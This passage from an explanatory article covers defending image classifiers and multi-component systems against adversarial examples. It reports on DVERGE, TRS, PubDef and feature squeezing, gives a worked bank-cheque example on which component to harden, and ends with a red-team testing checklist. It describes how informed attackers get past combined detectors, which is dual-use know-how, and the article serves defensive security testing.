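Developers can also train models to have different weaknesses. DVERGE and TRS do this by training a group of models together so that an attack on one is less likely to fool the rest. The PubDef paper combined each method with adversarial training and tested it against attacks transferred from public models. On CIFAR-10, the TRS group was right 66.7% of the time under attack and the DVERGE group 59.6%, compared with 68.8% for a single robust model. On the harder CIFAR-100, TRS did better than the single model under attack, with 39.1% against 32.8%, but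 was less accurate on ordinary pictures.

The similarity between attacks can also help defenders. On CIFAR-10, PubDef was trained against only four of the 264 combinations. Its accuracy was 90.3% against those four and at least 88.6% against each of the others.

### Which component to harden

Collado and Stangl's hypothesis suggests hardening the component that is easiest to copy. A developer might instead harden the component whose failure does the most damage, which may not be the same one.

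Suppose a bank's cheque system has a public digit reader and a private fraud model. Attacks on the digit reader change the final amount 80% of the time, but a limit on automatic deposits keeps the loss to $100. Attacks on the fraud model succeed only 10% of the time, but each success lets a forged cheque through and costs $2,000. The bank can afford to harden only one component, which would cut the success rate of attacks on it to a quarter of its current value. The table shows the expected loss per attempt.

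| Bank's choice | Attack on digit reader | Attack on fraud model | Loss if the attacker picks the costlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | $80 | $200 | $200 |
| Harden the digit reader | $20 | $200 | $200 |
| Harden the fraud model | $80 | $50 | $80 |

If an attacker would target the fraud model anyway, hardening that model saves $120 per attempt, even though it was already eight times harder to fool than the digit reader, and hardening the digit reader saves nothing. Once attacks on the fraud model succeed less than 4% of the time, the digit reader becomes the better target, and hardening the fraud model further brings no additional savings.

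Choosing by damage alone can also be a mistake. If attacks on the fraud model had succeeded only 2% of the time, they would have cost $40 per attempt on average, and the bank should have started with the digit reader. The choice should depend on the end-to-end success rate multiplied by the damage.

If one altered cheque instead has to fool both components, and they fail independently, the attack's success rate is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. Cutting either component's rate to a quarter of its value reduces this to 2%, so the bank should harden whichever component is cheaper to harden.

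Conventional adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, but its protection doesn't depend on secrecy. Wang and colleagues' attack still failed on 58% to 86% of pictures when it had full access. That attack took only ten steps, and a stronger one would probably succeed more often.

Hardening one component may also fail if the attacker can exploit weaknesses in another, as happened to most of the resizing defences in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*.

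### Combining weak defences

A developer who can't build one strong defence may try to combine several weak ones. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested such combinations against an attacker who knows every defence in use. One combination they attacked, feature squeezing, runs a classifier on the original picture, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, then rejects the picture if the answers differ too much. Its developers had reported detection rates of up to 99.74% on handwritten digits against attackers unaware of it. The informed attacker got past it on every picture tested, with alterations that He and colleagues judged small.

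They also combined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately, and rejected a picture if any of them raised an alarm. The attacker treated "detected" as an extra class and searched for a picture that would be put in any wrong class except "detected". This required an average L2 change of 0.11 without the detectors and 0.18 with all three, which was still too small to see.

The measured factor of 1.6 is a little below the factor of 2 expected if the four checks (the classifier and three detectors) were perpendicular. The detectors' weaknesses also overlapped. Attacks made on either of two detectors fooled the other about half the time and the third more than 90% of the time, but attacks made on the third fooled the first two only about 20% of the time.

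Developers of later defences often tested them against attackers who knew how the defence worked, but those tests were frequently too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried such adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and they conclude that testers can't automate adaptive attacks and have to tailor them to each defence.

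Combining defences works better when each one stops a different kind of attack. PubDef resists transfer attacks but not query attacks. On CIFAR-10, the Square query attack reduced its accuracy from 96.1% to 8.8% with 1,000 queries. Adding random noise to each input raised accuracy under the same attack to 79.8%, but lowered accuracy without an attack to 88.9%. An attacker who repeated each query and averaged the answers could probably undo some of this gain.

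### Testing a system before an attacker does

A developer can apply these findings in the following order:

1. List what an outsider could get for each component: the same weights, a parent model, similar training data, or enough outputs to train an imitation. Assume that the outsider can identify any public component.
2. Attack each component that an outsider could copy. Use several proxies, a realistic budget and only inputs that the complete system handles correctly before the attack.
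3. Send every altered input through the complete system. Record each component's output, and count how often the final output is one the attacker would want.
4. Replace the other components one at a time with different versions and send the same inputs again. This shows which copies the attack depends on.
5. Repeat the attacks as someone who knows every defence, can query the system and designs the attack for it. Then repeat them on the assumption that one private component has leaked.
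6. Harden the component with the highest expected loss and return to step 2, because the attacker may now prefer another route.

The number of test attacks should depend on how much damage a successful attack would do. If none of 100 test attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%. In the bank example, a 3% success rate against the fraud model would cost the bank an average of $60 per attempt.
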